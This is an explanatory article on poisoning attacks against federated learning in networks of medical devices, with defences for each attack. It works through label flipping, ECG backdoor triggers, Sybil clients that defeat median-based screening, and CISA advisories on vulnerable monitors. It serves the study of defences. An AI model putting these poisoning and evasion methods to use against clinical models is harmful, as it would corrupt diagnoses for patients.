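# Federated Data Sanitisation Against Poisoning in Networks of Medical Devices

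## Medical devices, federated learning and poisoned data

The Internet of Medical Things (IoMT) consists of networked medical devices, such as wearables, bedside monitors, infusion pumps and scanners, and the gateways and servers they report to. The devices' records are useful for machine learning, but hospitals often cannot gather them in one place. In federated learning, many data holders instead train one shared model, each on its own records, and send a central server only their changes to the model. Because nobody sees all the records, false ones can enter training unnoticed, and a model that learns from them may make the errors an attacker wants. Federated data sanitisation means trying to find such records where they are stored and remove or repair them before the model learns from them.

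### From the sensor to the server

A group of heart patients might wear monitors that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat. The monitors train a shared arrhythmia classifier, a model that classifies the trace of one beat as normal or as one of several irregular types.

Electrodes on the skin pick up the signal, and the monitor digitises it and cuts it into beats. A gateway, usually the patient's phone or a small hub beside the bed, relays data between the monitor and the hospital. At the hospital, a cardiologist reads and labels the doubtful stretches, and the labels go back to the monitor. The server, perhaps run by the manufacturer, sits above the hospitals and coordinates training across all the patients.

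A client is a participant that trains on its own records. Here each monitor is a client, though in other networks the client is the gateway or the whole hospital. Clients can run on very modest hardware. *Federated Learning with Gramian Angular Fields for Privacy-Preserving ECG Classification* (2025) describes an ECG classifier trained across a server, a laptop and a Raspberry Pi 4 (a cheap single-board computer), and reports an accuracy of 95.18%. *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (2026) is a feasibility study for wearables so limited that the model has to fit in five kilobytes.

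The same study suggests why federated learning is useful here. The MIT-BIH database, the standard benchmark for arrhythmia classifiers, holds a little over 110,000 labelled heartbeats from just 47 people. At seventy beats a minute, a single wearer produces about 100,000 beats a day. Heartbeats are therefore plentiful, but variety among hearts is scarce, and it is spread across wearers whose records cannot easily be pooled.

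### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google designed federated learning with mobile phones in mind and introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Training proceeds in rounds, each with the same four steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters.
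2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own records. It works through them in small batches and nudges the parameters after each batch to reduce the error.
3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. (Sending the whole retrained model comes to the same thing, since the server can do the subtraction.)
4. The server averages what it has received, and the result is the model for the next round.

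In step 2, a client with more records takes more training steps. With batches of 50 beats and five passes over the data, a monitor holding 600 labelled beats takes 60 training steps per round, while one holding 100 takes 10.

Averaging separately trained models does not always work. McMahan and colleagues tested it on two small networks that read handwritten digits. When the networks started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either network alone. Step 1 provides this shared start in every round.

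The averaging rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging, which Yurdem, Kuzlu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated learning*, call the most popular strategy in the field. Suppose *k* clients take part in a round. Write *w* for the current parameters, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ for the parameters the clients end with, *n*₁ to *n*ₖ for the number of records each client holds, and *n* for the total of those numbers. The new model *w*′ is

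*w*′ = (*n*₁/*n*)·*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*w*₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)·*w*ₖ

The fractions add up to one, so the same rule in terms of the updates Δ₁ = *w*₁ − *w*, and so on, is

*w*′ = *w* + (*n*₁/*n*)·Δ₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·Δ₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)·Δₖ

Now follow a single parameter, currently at 0.500, through a round with three monitors. The numbers are invented for the illustration.

| Monitor | Labelled beats | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
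|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.060 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.04 | +0.012 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.052 |

The parameter rises to 0.552. Monitor C's update was large and in the opposite direction, but it received only a tenth of the weight because C held a tenth of the records. A plain average, which weights every client equally, would reverse the direction of the change. It would give (0.10 + 0.04 − 0.20)/3 = −0.02, and the parameter would fall to 0.480.

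Not all papers on defences use the weighted form. *Try to Avoid Attacks* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a study of federated data sanitisation for medical devices, and *Federated Learning based on Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks in IoT* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022) both give every client equal weight. Equal weights let a client with a handful of records influence the average as much as one with thousands. Weighting by records has a different weakness, because the server usually has to rely on each client to report its own count. If monitor C claimed 9,100 beats instead of 100, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.91, and the parameter would drop to about 0.325.

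FedAvg has no defence against poisoning. McMahan and colleagues, who invented it, list clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems a real system must handle, but leave them outside the scope of their work.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means altering or adding training records so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred fabricated ECG traces to a monitor's stored data, all labelled as a dangerous rhythm, so that the classifier raises false alarms. Which defences can work depends on whether the attacker only supplies bad records to an honest client or controls the client's software.

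In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label and leaves the measurement alone. Chen and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, relabelling images marked "Mass" as "Nodule". The images themselves are genuine, so a check on image quality would not detect the change.

Heartbeat data is particularly exposed to labelling errors. McMahan and colleagues thought federated learning best suited to tasks where the label comes with the data. For example, a person typing a word supplies the right answer for a model that predicts the next word. A heartbeat recording does not come with a diagnosis, so a person or another program has to label it, which adds another opportunity for error.

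A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern of the attacker's choosing, the trigger. Chen and colleagues write the poisoned record as

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

where *x* is the original record, *p* is the trigger pattern, and *m* is a mask with the value 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Their records are images, but the recipe carries over to an ECG trace. The mask might pick out ten consecutive samples just after the main spike and *p* might be a small notch. The attacker stamps the notch on some dangerous beats, labels them "normal" and lets the monitor train. If the attack works, the classifier goes on recognising dangerous beats as before, except that any beat with the notch comes out as normal.

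Two measurements describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test records that the model classifies correctly. If it classifies 940 of 1,000 test beats correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the attacker stamps the notch on 200 dangerous beats and the model classifies 150 of them as normal, the attack success rate is 75%.

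Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. If an attacker targets a type of heartbeat that makes up 2% of the test set, and the poisoned model misclassifies every one, clean accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, which could be mistaken for a slightly worse training run. A backdoor may not lower clean accuracy at all. Under label flipping, some errors counted as attack successes would happen anyway, because an unpoisoned model also mistakes some masses for nodules. The proper baseline is the unpoisoned model's rate of the same error, which is rarely zero.

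Finally, clients' data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when their distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues point out that the model's average error on one client's records can then be an arbitrarily bad estimate of its average error on everyone's. If the server had distributed the records among clients at random, the two would be equal in expectation.

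Heart data is a natural example of non-IID data because, as *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026) points out, each person has a distinct cardiac baseline. The study claims that federated learning solves this problem because each device first calibrates a model to its own wearer. This seems too optimistic, at least for plain FedAvg, which averages the calibrated models at the end of every round. The study of five-kilobyte models lists slow training on non-IID data among FedAvg's problems. Non-IID data also makes poisoning harder to detect, because an uncompromised monitor on an unusual heart will send an unusual update.

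### Why the server cannot simply look

The server cannot inspect the records and remove the bad ones, because in McMahan and colleagues' design the training data never leave the client. Li and colleagues note that methods that find poison by analysing the training set therefore do not carry over directly. In medicine, the law is a large part of the reason for using this design. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Federated Learning for the Internet of Healthcare Things* (Mosaiyebzadeh, Pouriyeh and colleagues, 2023) lists the American health-privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, among the reasons why organisations struggle to collect enough patient data centrally. If the server collected the ECG traces to check them, it would bring back the pooling of records that federated learning was meant to avoid.

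The server could, to some extent, reconstruct training data from the updates. Mosaiyebzadeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers recovered private training data within a few iterations from shared gradients, which are used to compute updates. But a server that did this to look for poison would breach patients' privacy, and designers try to prevent it. One method is secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, not the individual ones. McMahan and colleagues also suggest sending updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, since averaging does not require knowing who sent what. Both measures protect patients but make it harder to trace a bad update to the monitor that sent it.

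### Two places to stop the poison

That leaves two points at which a defender can act before poison reaches the shared model.

The defender can filter records on the client before training begins. For example, software on the monitor can drop heartbeats whose labels do not fit their shape. The defender can also screen updates at the server after training, rejecting or down-weighting those that look suspect. Chen and colleagues filter records and compare their results with three screening methods, including Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Li and colleagues screen updates too, but for cars rather than patients. If the server has a trusted test set, their method tests each client's model on it and removes the clients whose models fail.

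Strictly, data sanitisation means filtering records, which differs in practice from screening model updates. Suppose monitor A holds 600 beats, of which 20 are false. A good filter removes the 20, and the model trains on the other 580. Screening can only accept, shrink or reject the monitor's update as a whole. Rejecting it discards what the model might have learned from the 580 genuine beats, and the 20 false ones stay in the monitor's memory, where they can affect the next round of training.

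Filtering depends on the client's cooperation, whereas screening does not. An attacker who controls the monitor's software can skip the filter, or can leave the records alone and tamper with the update itself, which Mosaiyebzadeh and colleagues class separately as model poisoning. Cleaning the records does not help against model poisoning.

### Where the idea came from

Cleaning training data to remove attacks is older than federated learning. In the late 2000s, it was a problem for people who protected computer networks with anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed adding a "sanitization phase" to the training of such detectors in *Casting out Demons*.

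They cut 300 hours of recorded traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, a "micro-model", on each. Every micro-model then voted on every packet in a further stretch of training traffic, 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. They removed packets whose average vote exceeded a threshold *V* and trained the final detector on the rest. They reasoned that any particular attack is brief, so it will have corrupted only a few slices, and the micro-models trained on clean slices will outvote the others. With equally weighted votes and a threshold of 0.35, the method removes an attack as long as fewer than 65% of the micro-models have learned to accept it.

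On the busiest of the three web hosts tested, a detector called Anagram went from catching none of the attack packets to catching all of them, while its false alarm rate rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%. Another detector, Payl, went from catching none to catching about 77%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%.

Cretu and colleagues reported that this fails when the same attack packet is in every slice. When they planted one, detection on the busiest host fell from 100% to 29% because there was no longer a clean majority of slices. They proposed that each site share its model of abnormal traffic, but not the traffic itself, so that other sites could use the model to re-examine their own training data. This was a forerunner of federated sanitisation, some years before anyone called it "federated". In an earlier paper, *Data Sanitization*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues warned that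 the procedure also removes rare but legitimate events. This matters more in medicine than it did in networking, because an arrhythmia that comes on for ten minutes a week would look very much like an attack to a scheme of this kind.

A little later, researchers began to study the poisoning of classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories as the arrhythmia model does. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* traces this research to work by Biggio and colleagues in 2012. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues then applied it to medicine in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, published online in July 2014 and in the journal's November 2015 issue. They built a general procedure for generating malicious records and tested it on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The added records could push a model towards a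 particular diagnosis or make it unreliable. An attacker could use summary statistics instead of the training data, and in some cases the attack worked without either, though less well.

As a defence, they proposed monitoring a model's accuracy and treating unexpected changes as a sign of tampering. This can reveal a problem, but it is not sanitisation in the strict sense, because it does not identify the offending records. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, still hold that a small number of manipulated samples can compromise a medical model. By the time Chen and colleagues published their filter in 2022, a central inspector could no longer access the records, so the search for bad ones had to take place on the devices.

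## How bad data and attackers get into a medical device network

Whether a filter on a heart monitor can catch a false record depends on how the record got there and whether the attacker also controls the filter. Before a monitor trains on a heartbeat, the signal passes through electrodes, the device's own software and usually a gateway, and someone labels it. The monitor then sends its model update to a server, which may not be trustworthy either. Faults or attacks can occur at each of these points.

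### From the electrode to the server

A lot of bad data is accidental. An electrode comes loose or a battery runs low, and the monitor stores a distorted trace alongside the good ones. When somebody falsifies readings on purpose, security researchers call it false data injection. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the danger to treatment, since a system that acts on corrupted readings might give the wrong dose or miss an intervention. Federated learning adds a slower danger, because if the monitor also trains on the false reading, the error can spread to the model that every other patient's monitor uses.

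An attacker may be able to send false readings without touching the sensor. The Frontier X2 is a wearable heart monitor that sends its readings to a phone app over Bluetooth. CISA's *Fourth Frontier Frontier X Mobile Application, Frontier X2* (2026), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that the app did not check whether the device connecting to it was genuine. Somebody within Bluetooth range could pose as the wearer's monitor and send the app invented heart rates, breathing rates and other health data. The weakness scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity, although nobody can exploit it over the internet. When the advisory came out in May 2026, the manufacturer was still working on a fix. The advisory does not cover federated learning, but if an app like this were a client, it would train on the invented readings along with the real ones.

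The device's own software is another way in. The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that tracks a patient's ECG, blood pressure, blood oxygen, breathing and temperature. In January 2025 CISA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, both issued warnings about it. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports on three versions of the monitor's firmware, its built-in software. All three contained a hidden function that contacts a fixed internet address and can download and run files from it without checking them. The address belonged to a university, not to the manufacturer. ("Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a device, and is unrelated to the backdoors that a model can learn.)

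CISA considered whether the function was a crude way to deliver software updates and judged this very unlikely. The function did not check the files, track versions or record what it overwrote, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. However, CISA only saw the monitor try to connect to the university's address, and did not see any exchange with it.

The monitor also sent patient data to that address. When CISA's researchers tested it on a simulated network, with the usual sensors attached and an invented patient, it began sending the data as soon as it had started up. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an attacker who took over a monitor could corrupt its data, and could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. Many federated learning defences assume that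 most clients are honest, but if a ward has forty identical monitors, an attacker can use one flaw to compromise all of them.

Contec's first repairs did not remove the hidden function, which CISA still found in a version the company sent in December 2024. The patch that the FDA announced in July 2025 removed the monitor's networking altogether, so staff can read a patched monitor only at the bedside, and it cannot take part in federated learning.

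Data may also be unprotected as it travels from the device to the gateway. A 2026 CISA notice lists a blood glucose meter, sold under the Apollo Pharmacy name, that transmits without encryption. CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* records that the Contec monitor also sent patient data unencrypted, which exposed it to anyone positioned between the monitor and its destination. Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the data. To prevent changes as well, the gateway has to verify who sent each reading and that it arrived unaltered.

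Gateways are attractive targets. In *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026) point out that the gateway in many smart hospitals authenticates devices and enforces rules on which messages may pass. An attacker who takes one over can therefore flood the network and poison the training at the same time. In their simulated hospital, 20 gateways are the clients and jointly train a model to detect network attacks. Each gateway holds the traffic of a group of devices, so capturing one gives an attacker control of far more training data than capturing a single monitor would.

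Labels often come from outside the device, either from a person, such as the cardiologist in the ECG example, or from a program. According to *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), software extracted the labels for CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,313 chest X-rays, from radiologists' written reports. Anyone able to alter such reports or the software could change the labels without touching an image. A careless or hostile person at a hospital's labelling desk could affect every monitor the hospital serves.

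An attacker can also enrol new devices instead of compromising existing ones. A Sybil is a fake client, typically one of many run by the same person. If a federation has 100 genuine monitors and weights every client equally, an attacker with 25 Sybils supplies a fifth of the average, and one with 100 supplies half. If the server instead weights clients by the number of records they report, the attacker needs fewer Sybils, because each can claim any number of records.

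AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is vulnerable to Sybils. The defence scores each client by how closely the direction of its update matches the median of all the clients in that round. If Sybils that send the same update outnumber the honest clients, they determine the median, and the honest clients look suspicious. The risk depends on who can join. It is small among twelve hospitals that know one another but considerable in a network open to anyone who downloads an app.

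### Three adversaries

For a defender, the route that an attacker took matters less than what the attacker now controls. There are three cases.

| Adversary | What it controls | Example | Can a filter on the client help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious data provider | Some of the records or labels | Someone posing as the wearer's monitor | Yes, if the false records stand out |
| Compromised client | The client's software, including the filter and the update | A captured gateway, or a Sybil | No |
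| Curious or hostile server | The updates it receives and the model it sends out | A coordinator that tries to reconstruct records | No |

Client-side filters are well suited to defending against a malicious data provider, because the client is honest and the filter runs as intended on all the records, false and genuine. The filter can still fail. A provider who knows how it works can make false records that look normal, and one who supplies most of a client's records can make the genuine ones look unusual. A patient who puts the monitor on someone else for an afternoon also counts as a malicious data provider, whatever the motive.

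An attacker who controls a client can skip the filter or tamper with the update afterwards, so the filter's accuracy doesn't matter. The server has to screen the updates or require proof that the filter ran and that the update came from the records the filter accepted.

Researchers do not always test the adversary they describe. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues assume an attacker who can change both a gateway's records and its training software, but they define only two attacks, flipping labels and adding a trigger to some of the records. A malicious data provider with enough access could carry out both. Stopping these attacks therefore does not show that a defence can stop everything a compromised client can do. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might craft updates that poison the model while imitating the direction of the honest ones.

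The type of adversary a break-in creates also depends on which machine is the client. Suppose an attacker takes over a bedside monitor like the Contec. If the monitor trains the model itself, it is a compromised client and its filter is useless. If it only passes readings to a gateway that does the training, the attacker is a malicious data provider, and a filter on the gateway may still catch the poisoned readings. This is a reason to put training and filtering on the gateway where possible, though if an attacker then captures the gateway, the defender can no longer trust the records of any patient behind it.

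An "honest-but-curious" server, the type AL-Mashakbah and colleagues assume, follows the rules but tries to learn about patients from what it receives. A hostile server also breaks the rules, for example by ignoring some clients' updates or sending out a model it has tampered with. It doesn't need to poison anyone's records because it already controls the result. Filtering doesn't protect against either server, since it removes false records and leaves the genuine ones that a curious server tries to learn about. It may even expose slightly more about patients if clients have to send the server summaries of their records to compare.

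### What the model gives away

A server that inspects a device's model update can sometimes reconstruct training records from it, as in an experiment that Mosaiyebzadeh and colleagues describe. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent this, but it also hides bad updates, so defenders compromise. In AL-Mashakbah and colleagues' design, the server receives the masked update along with an unmasked "sketch" that compresses it from 119,812 numbers to 1,024. They concede that the sketch has no cryptographic privacy guarantee.

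Membership inference recovers less information but is much easier to attempt. The attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Learning that it did can be harmless if the training data came from the general population, but it reveals that the person has cancer if the data came only from cancer patients.

The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they have trained on. In the version that Knolle and colleagues studied, the attacker gets the model's prediction for the target's record and compares its confidence with the levels expected if the record had been in the training data and if it had not. The attacker estimates those levels using other models, which they train or download.

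Researchers had mostly measured success across whole datasets. Knolle and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, measured it patient by patient. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, ECGs and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that any given record was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest. They then compared the two groups' confidence in the correct answer for that record:

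AUC = Φ( (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²) )

Here *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence among models trained on the record, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Confidence is on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty.

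In an invented example with a standard deviation of 0.8 in every group, an ordinary record might have group means of 3.1 and 3.0, which gives an AUC of about 0.54, barely better than chance. An unusual record might have means of 4.0 and 2.0 (confidence of roughly 98% and 88%), which gives an AUC of about 0.96.

Across whole datasets the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, and for some the attack was almost always right. The number of highly vulnerable patients depended heavily on the size of the model. On the skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 for about one in ten patients with the largest network in the comparison, and for none with the smallest. That dataset does not identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues counted each image as a separate person. The smallest networks had about 1.5 million parameters,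 far more than fit in five kilobytes. If the trend continues at smaller sizes, the tiny models that some wearables run should reveal less, but Knolle and colleagues did not test any.

For some patients in the ECG dataset, the attack still worked when the attacker had only one of the recording's twelve leads, and many wearables record only one lead. Knolle and colleagues also state that federated learning gives no protection, because the attack targets the finished model, wherever it was trained. Federated learning may even give attackers more access. Knolle and colleagues assume an outsider who can only ask the model for predictions, but in federated learning the server sends the whole model to the clients, so a compromised client can examine it directly.

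The study shows that an attacker can tell whether a record was in a model's training data, but not that an attacker can identify an anonymous patient or reconstruct a record. The patient-level results also depend on a demanding set-up with 200 models per dataset. Knolle and colleagues tried a less demanding attack on two public chest X-ray models, using one other public model for comparison, and reached overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. Some of that success may reflect differences between hospitals, because the records inside and outside each model's training data came from different hospitals.

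The patients whose privacy was most at risk tended to belong to groups that were rare in the data. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were about thirteen times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. This complicates sanitisation, since unusual records are also the ones a filter is most likely to mistake for poison. Deleting them would protect those patients' privacy, but the model would learn less about people like them.

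Knolle and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. In their experiments, stronger noise made the attack less successful. However, AL-Mashakbah and colleagues note that differential privacy does not directly prevent poisoning, and that the noise can make it harder for an intrusion detector to tell attacks from normal traffic.

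A follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), describes a related harm that needs no attacker. Training on a patient's past records also shifted the model's predictions for that patient's later records, including some from after the patient's health had changed. In some cases the model seems to have identified the patient rather than the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Heart monitors look particularly exposed, since each one trains on its wearer's heartbeats and then classifies that wearer's heartbeats for months.

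### Knocking clients offline

Denial of service means making a device or network unavailable, for example by flooding it with traffic or crashing it. The immediate clinical danger is that staff may lose contact with a monitor. Such weaknesses are fairly common in consumer devices too. CISA's *Qardio Heart Health IOS and Android Application and QardioARM A100* lists denial of service among the possible results of flaws in a heart-health app and its companion device.

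It can also distort training without a single false record. In the earlier example with three monitors, FedAvg raised a parameter from 0.500 to 0.552, mainly because of monitor A. If an attacker knocks A offline for that round, only B's update of +0.04 and C's of −0.20 remain. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the change is

0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × (−0.20) = −0.02

The parameter now falls to 0.480, even though every record and update was genuine. In a large federation, losing one client would hardly matter, but losing a whole hospital might, particularly if it treats patients the others rarely see. A filter on the client cannot help because the client has no false data to remove.

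### Known weaknesses and known attacks

Haider and colleagues cite the 2020 ransomware attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital as an example of how an attack on a hospital can endanger a patient. The device notices, by contrast, describe what an attacker could do. When CISA published its notices on the Contec monitor, the Frontier X2 and the glucose meter, it had received no reports of anyone publicly exploiting their flaws. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the Contec flaws.

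The Contec and Frontier notices do not document the poisoning of a shared medical model either. Chen and colleagues and AL-Mashakbah and colleagues report only poisoning attacks that they ran themselves as experiments. The evidence here shows that attackers could get into some medical devices and that poisoning works in experiments, but not that anyone has poisoned a medical federation in clinical use.

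The lack of reported exploitation is only weakly reassuring, because the hidden function in the Contec monitor kept no record of the files it replaced. A hospital could have had an intrusion without knowing. Falsified labels would be even harder to notice, because they need not involve any broken software.

Manufacturers can often repair such flaws without taking the device off the network, but the repair may take months. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* covers weaknesses in all versions of two patient monitor models that could let an attacker manipulate how the monitors work. Medtronic (2025) published its own bulletin on them in July 2025 and announced the final security updates in May 2026.

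## What poisoned records do to the shared model

Once a client holds false records, ordinary training is enough for them to affect the shared model. The extent of the damage depends largely on whether other clients hold genuine records that contradict them.

### From a false record to a bad update

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between the label it predicts for each record and the label supplied. For a beat that is in fact dangerous, let *c* be the arrhythmia classifier's confidence that it is dangerous, and let *y* be 1 if the beat is labelled "dangerous" and 0 if it is labelled "normal". With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, a training step pushes the model's score for that beat in proportion to *y* − *c*.

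If the model is 90% confident in the correct label, a record with that label pushes the score up by 0.1 units and one with a flipped label pushes it down by 0.9, so one beat with a flipped label cancels out nine correctly labelled ones.

The advantage shrinks as the model gives way. If a fraction *q* of otherwise identical dangerous beats have flipped labels, the pushes in the two directions balance when

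(1 − *q*)·(1 − *c*) = *q*·*c*

which simplifies to *c* = 1 − *q*. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model settles at 90% confidence and still classifies the beat correctly. It changes its answer only when more than half of the labels are false. This assumes that all the records train a single model together, which is only roughly true of a federation.

### Label flipping

An attacker who flips labels picks a source class and a target class, then relabels records from the source class as the target class. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that the attack requires no knowledge of the model's architecture, its loss function or the overall distribution of the data. Somebody who labels records at a hospital could therefore carry it out.

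The calculation above suggests that the attacker needs a large share of the source class, and that the number of clients they control matters less. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) supports this with an image-classification experiment on ten clients, in which the attacker relabelled images of the class "circle". With one malicious client, which held 31 of the 1,381 circles, the attack success rate stayed at 0.60%, the same as without an attack. Although five malicious clients had half of the weight in FedAvg, they did no better, because they held only 21.4% of the circles. Three malicious clients that held 64.3% of the circles raised the rate to 12.60% after 50 rounds. That is much less than the calculation predicts, perhaps because real images of a class are not interchangeable.

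The result on heartbeat data was less reassuring. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* describes label flipping on 26,490 beats from the MIT-BIH database, half for training and half for testing, with five beat types and five clients. In split federated learning, each client trains only the first layers of the network and a server trains the rest. FedAvg then combines the clients' layers. The table gives the model's accuracy on the test beats.

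| What the bad clients did to their labels | No bad clients | One of five | Two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed every label to the same class | 88.87% | 86.99% | 33.87% |
| Changed one class to the class least like it | 88.87% | 87.99% | 76.67% |
| Changed one class to another that the model recognises well | 88.87% | 88.23% | 83.19% |

One bad client made little difference, but two that relabelled everything ruined the model. They held only 40% of the records, so by the simple calculation the model should have survived. Accuracy also depended on where the network was divided. When clients trained three layers instead of two, a single client that relabelled everything reduced accuracy to 75%. The clients had random, equal portions of the data, and beats from the same people could appear in both training and testing, so results might differ for real monitors with one wearer each.

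The smaller falls in the last two rows may hide a serious failure on the one type of beat that each attack targeted.

A steady accuracy figure can also mislead because a model that ignores its input will look robust to mild poisoning. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on healthcare AI that adds new experiments, reports random label flipping in centrally trained models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, kept an accuracy of 0.885 with 10% of labels flipped but dropped to 0.115 with half flipped. The two figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the model predicted the same outcome for every patient before the attack and the opposite outcome for every patient once half the labels were flipped.

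### Backdoors and their triggers

To plant a backdoor, the attacker alters the measurement as well as the label. Chen and colleagues' formula for the altered record was

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

where *m* marks the positions to change and *p* is the trigger pattern. It applies to each sample of a signal separately. Here it is for four successive samples of a heartbeat, with invented values in millivolts:

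| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *x* | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask, *m* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern, *p* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Altered, *x*′ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

A backdoor usually needs far fewer records than label flipping because correct records do less to counteract it. When an attacker relabels ordinary dangerous beats as normal, every correctly labelled dangerous beat in the federation counteracts the false labels. But if no genuine beat contains the trigger, the model learns what the trigger means only from the attacker's records.

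A trigger in a photograph might be a small coloured square that a person could notice, but a trigger in a heart signal can look like ordinary noise. *TrojanTime* (2025), a study of backdoors in time series, compares random and fixed patterns with a "powerline" pattern, named after the hum that mains electricity leaves in recordings. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates a trigger that makes a classifier label an arrhythmia as normal, whether the input is the ECG as a series of numbers or a picture of the trace.

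Wearables also record movement. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked models that use motion sensors to recognise what wearers are doing or to identify them by their walk. They report success on several datasets with very small changes to the signal. A trigger could be a faint, regular wobble added to the wearer's real movement. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) proposes generating a different, realistic trigger for each recording, so a defender has no single shape to search for.

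Disguising the trigger as noise, such as mains hum, has drawbacks for the attacker. If genuine, correctly labelled recordings also contain hum, the model will learn from them to ignore it. If the backdoor works anyway, ordinary hum may set it off by accident and expose the attack. The attacker also has to add the trigger to the signal again when the model is in use, which for a heart monitor may mean a second break-in.

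### Why averaging weakens poison but may not remove it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten monitors with equal numbers of records train the arrhythmia classifier, and one of them holds beats with the notch trigger. Let *v* be how strongly the notch pushes the model towards "normal". It starts at 0, and once it reaches 1.5, the model classifies a typical dangerous beat with the notch as normal.

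Each round, training on the poisoned monitor raises *v* by 1.0. If training on the other nine monitors doesn't change *v*, the average rises by only 0.1, and the backdoor has no effect yet. But the next round starts from the averaged model, so the poisoned monitor adds another 0.1. After 15 rounds *v* reaches 1.5, so averaging has only delayed the backdoor.

Honest training does usually disturb a backdoor, because a network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Suppose that each honest monitor's training shrinks *v* by 5% per round. With one poisoned client among *k*, the new value *v*′ is

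*v*′ = *v* + 1.0/*k* − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)·0.05·*v*

| After round | *v* with 10 clients | *v* with 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 2.22 | 0.20 |

With one poisoned client in ten, the backdoor starts working in round 25. It never works with one in a hundred, because honest training removes it as fast as the poisoned client can build it up. Ten poisoned clients in a hundred would produce exactly the same results as one in ten, so the outcome in this example depends on the proportion of poisoned clients, not their number.

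The example overstates the attacker's influence in one respect, because a poisoned monitor's push gets smaller as the model learns the trigger. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round. If the server picks clients at random, the poison arrives in bursts and its effect fades in between. If the attacker stops after round 50 in the ten-client federation, *v* falls below 1.5 within six rounds.

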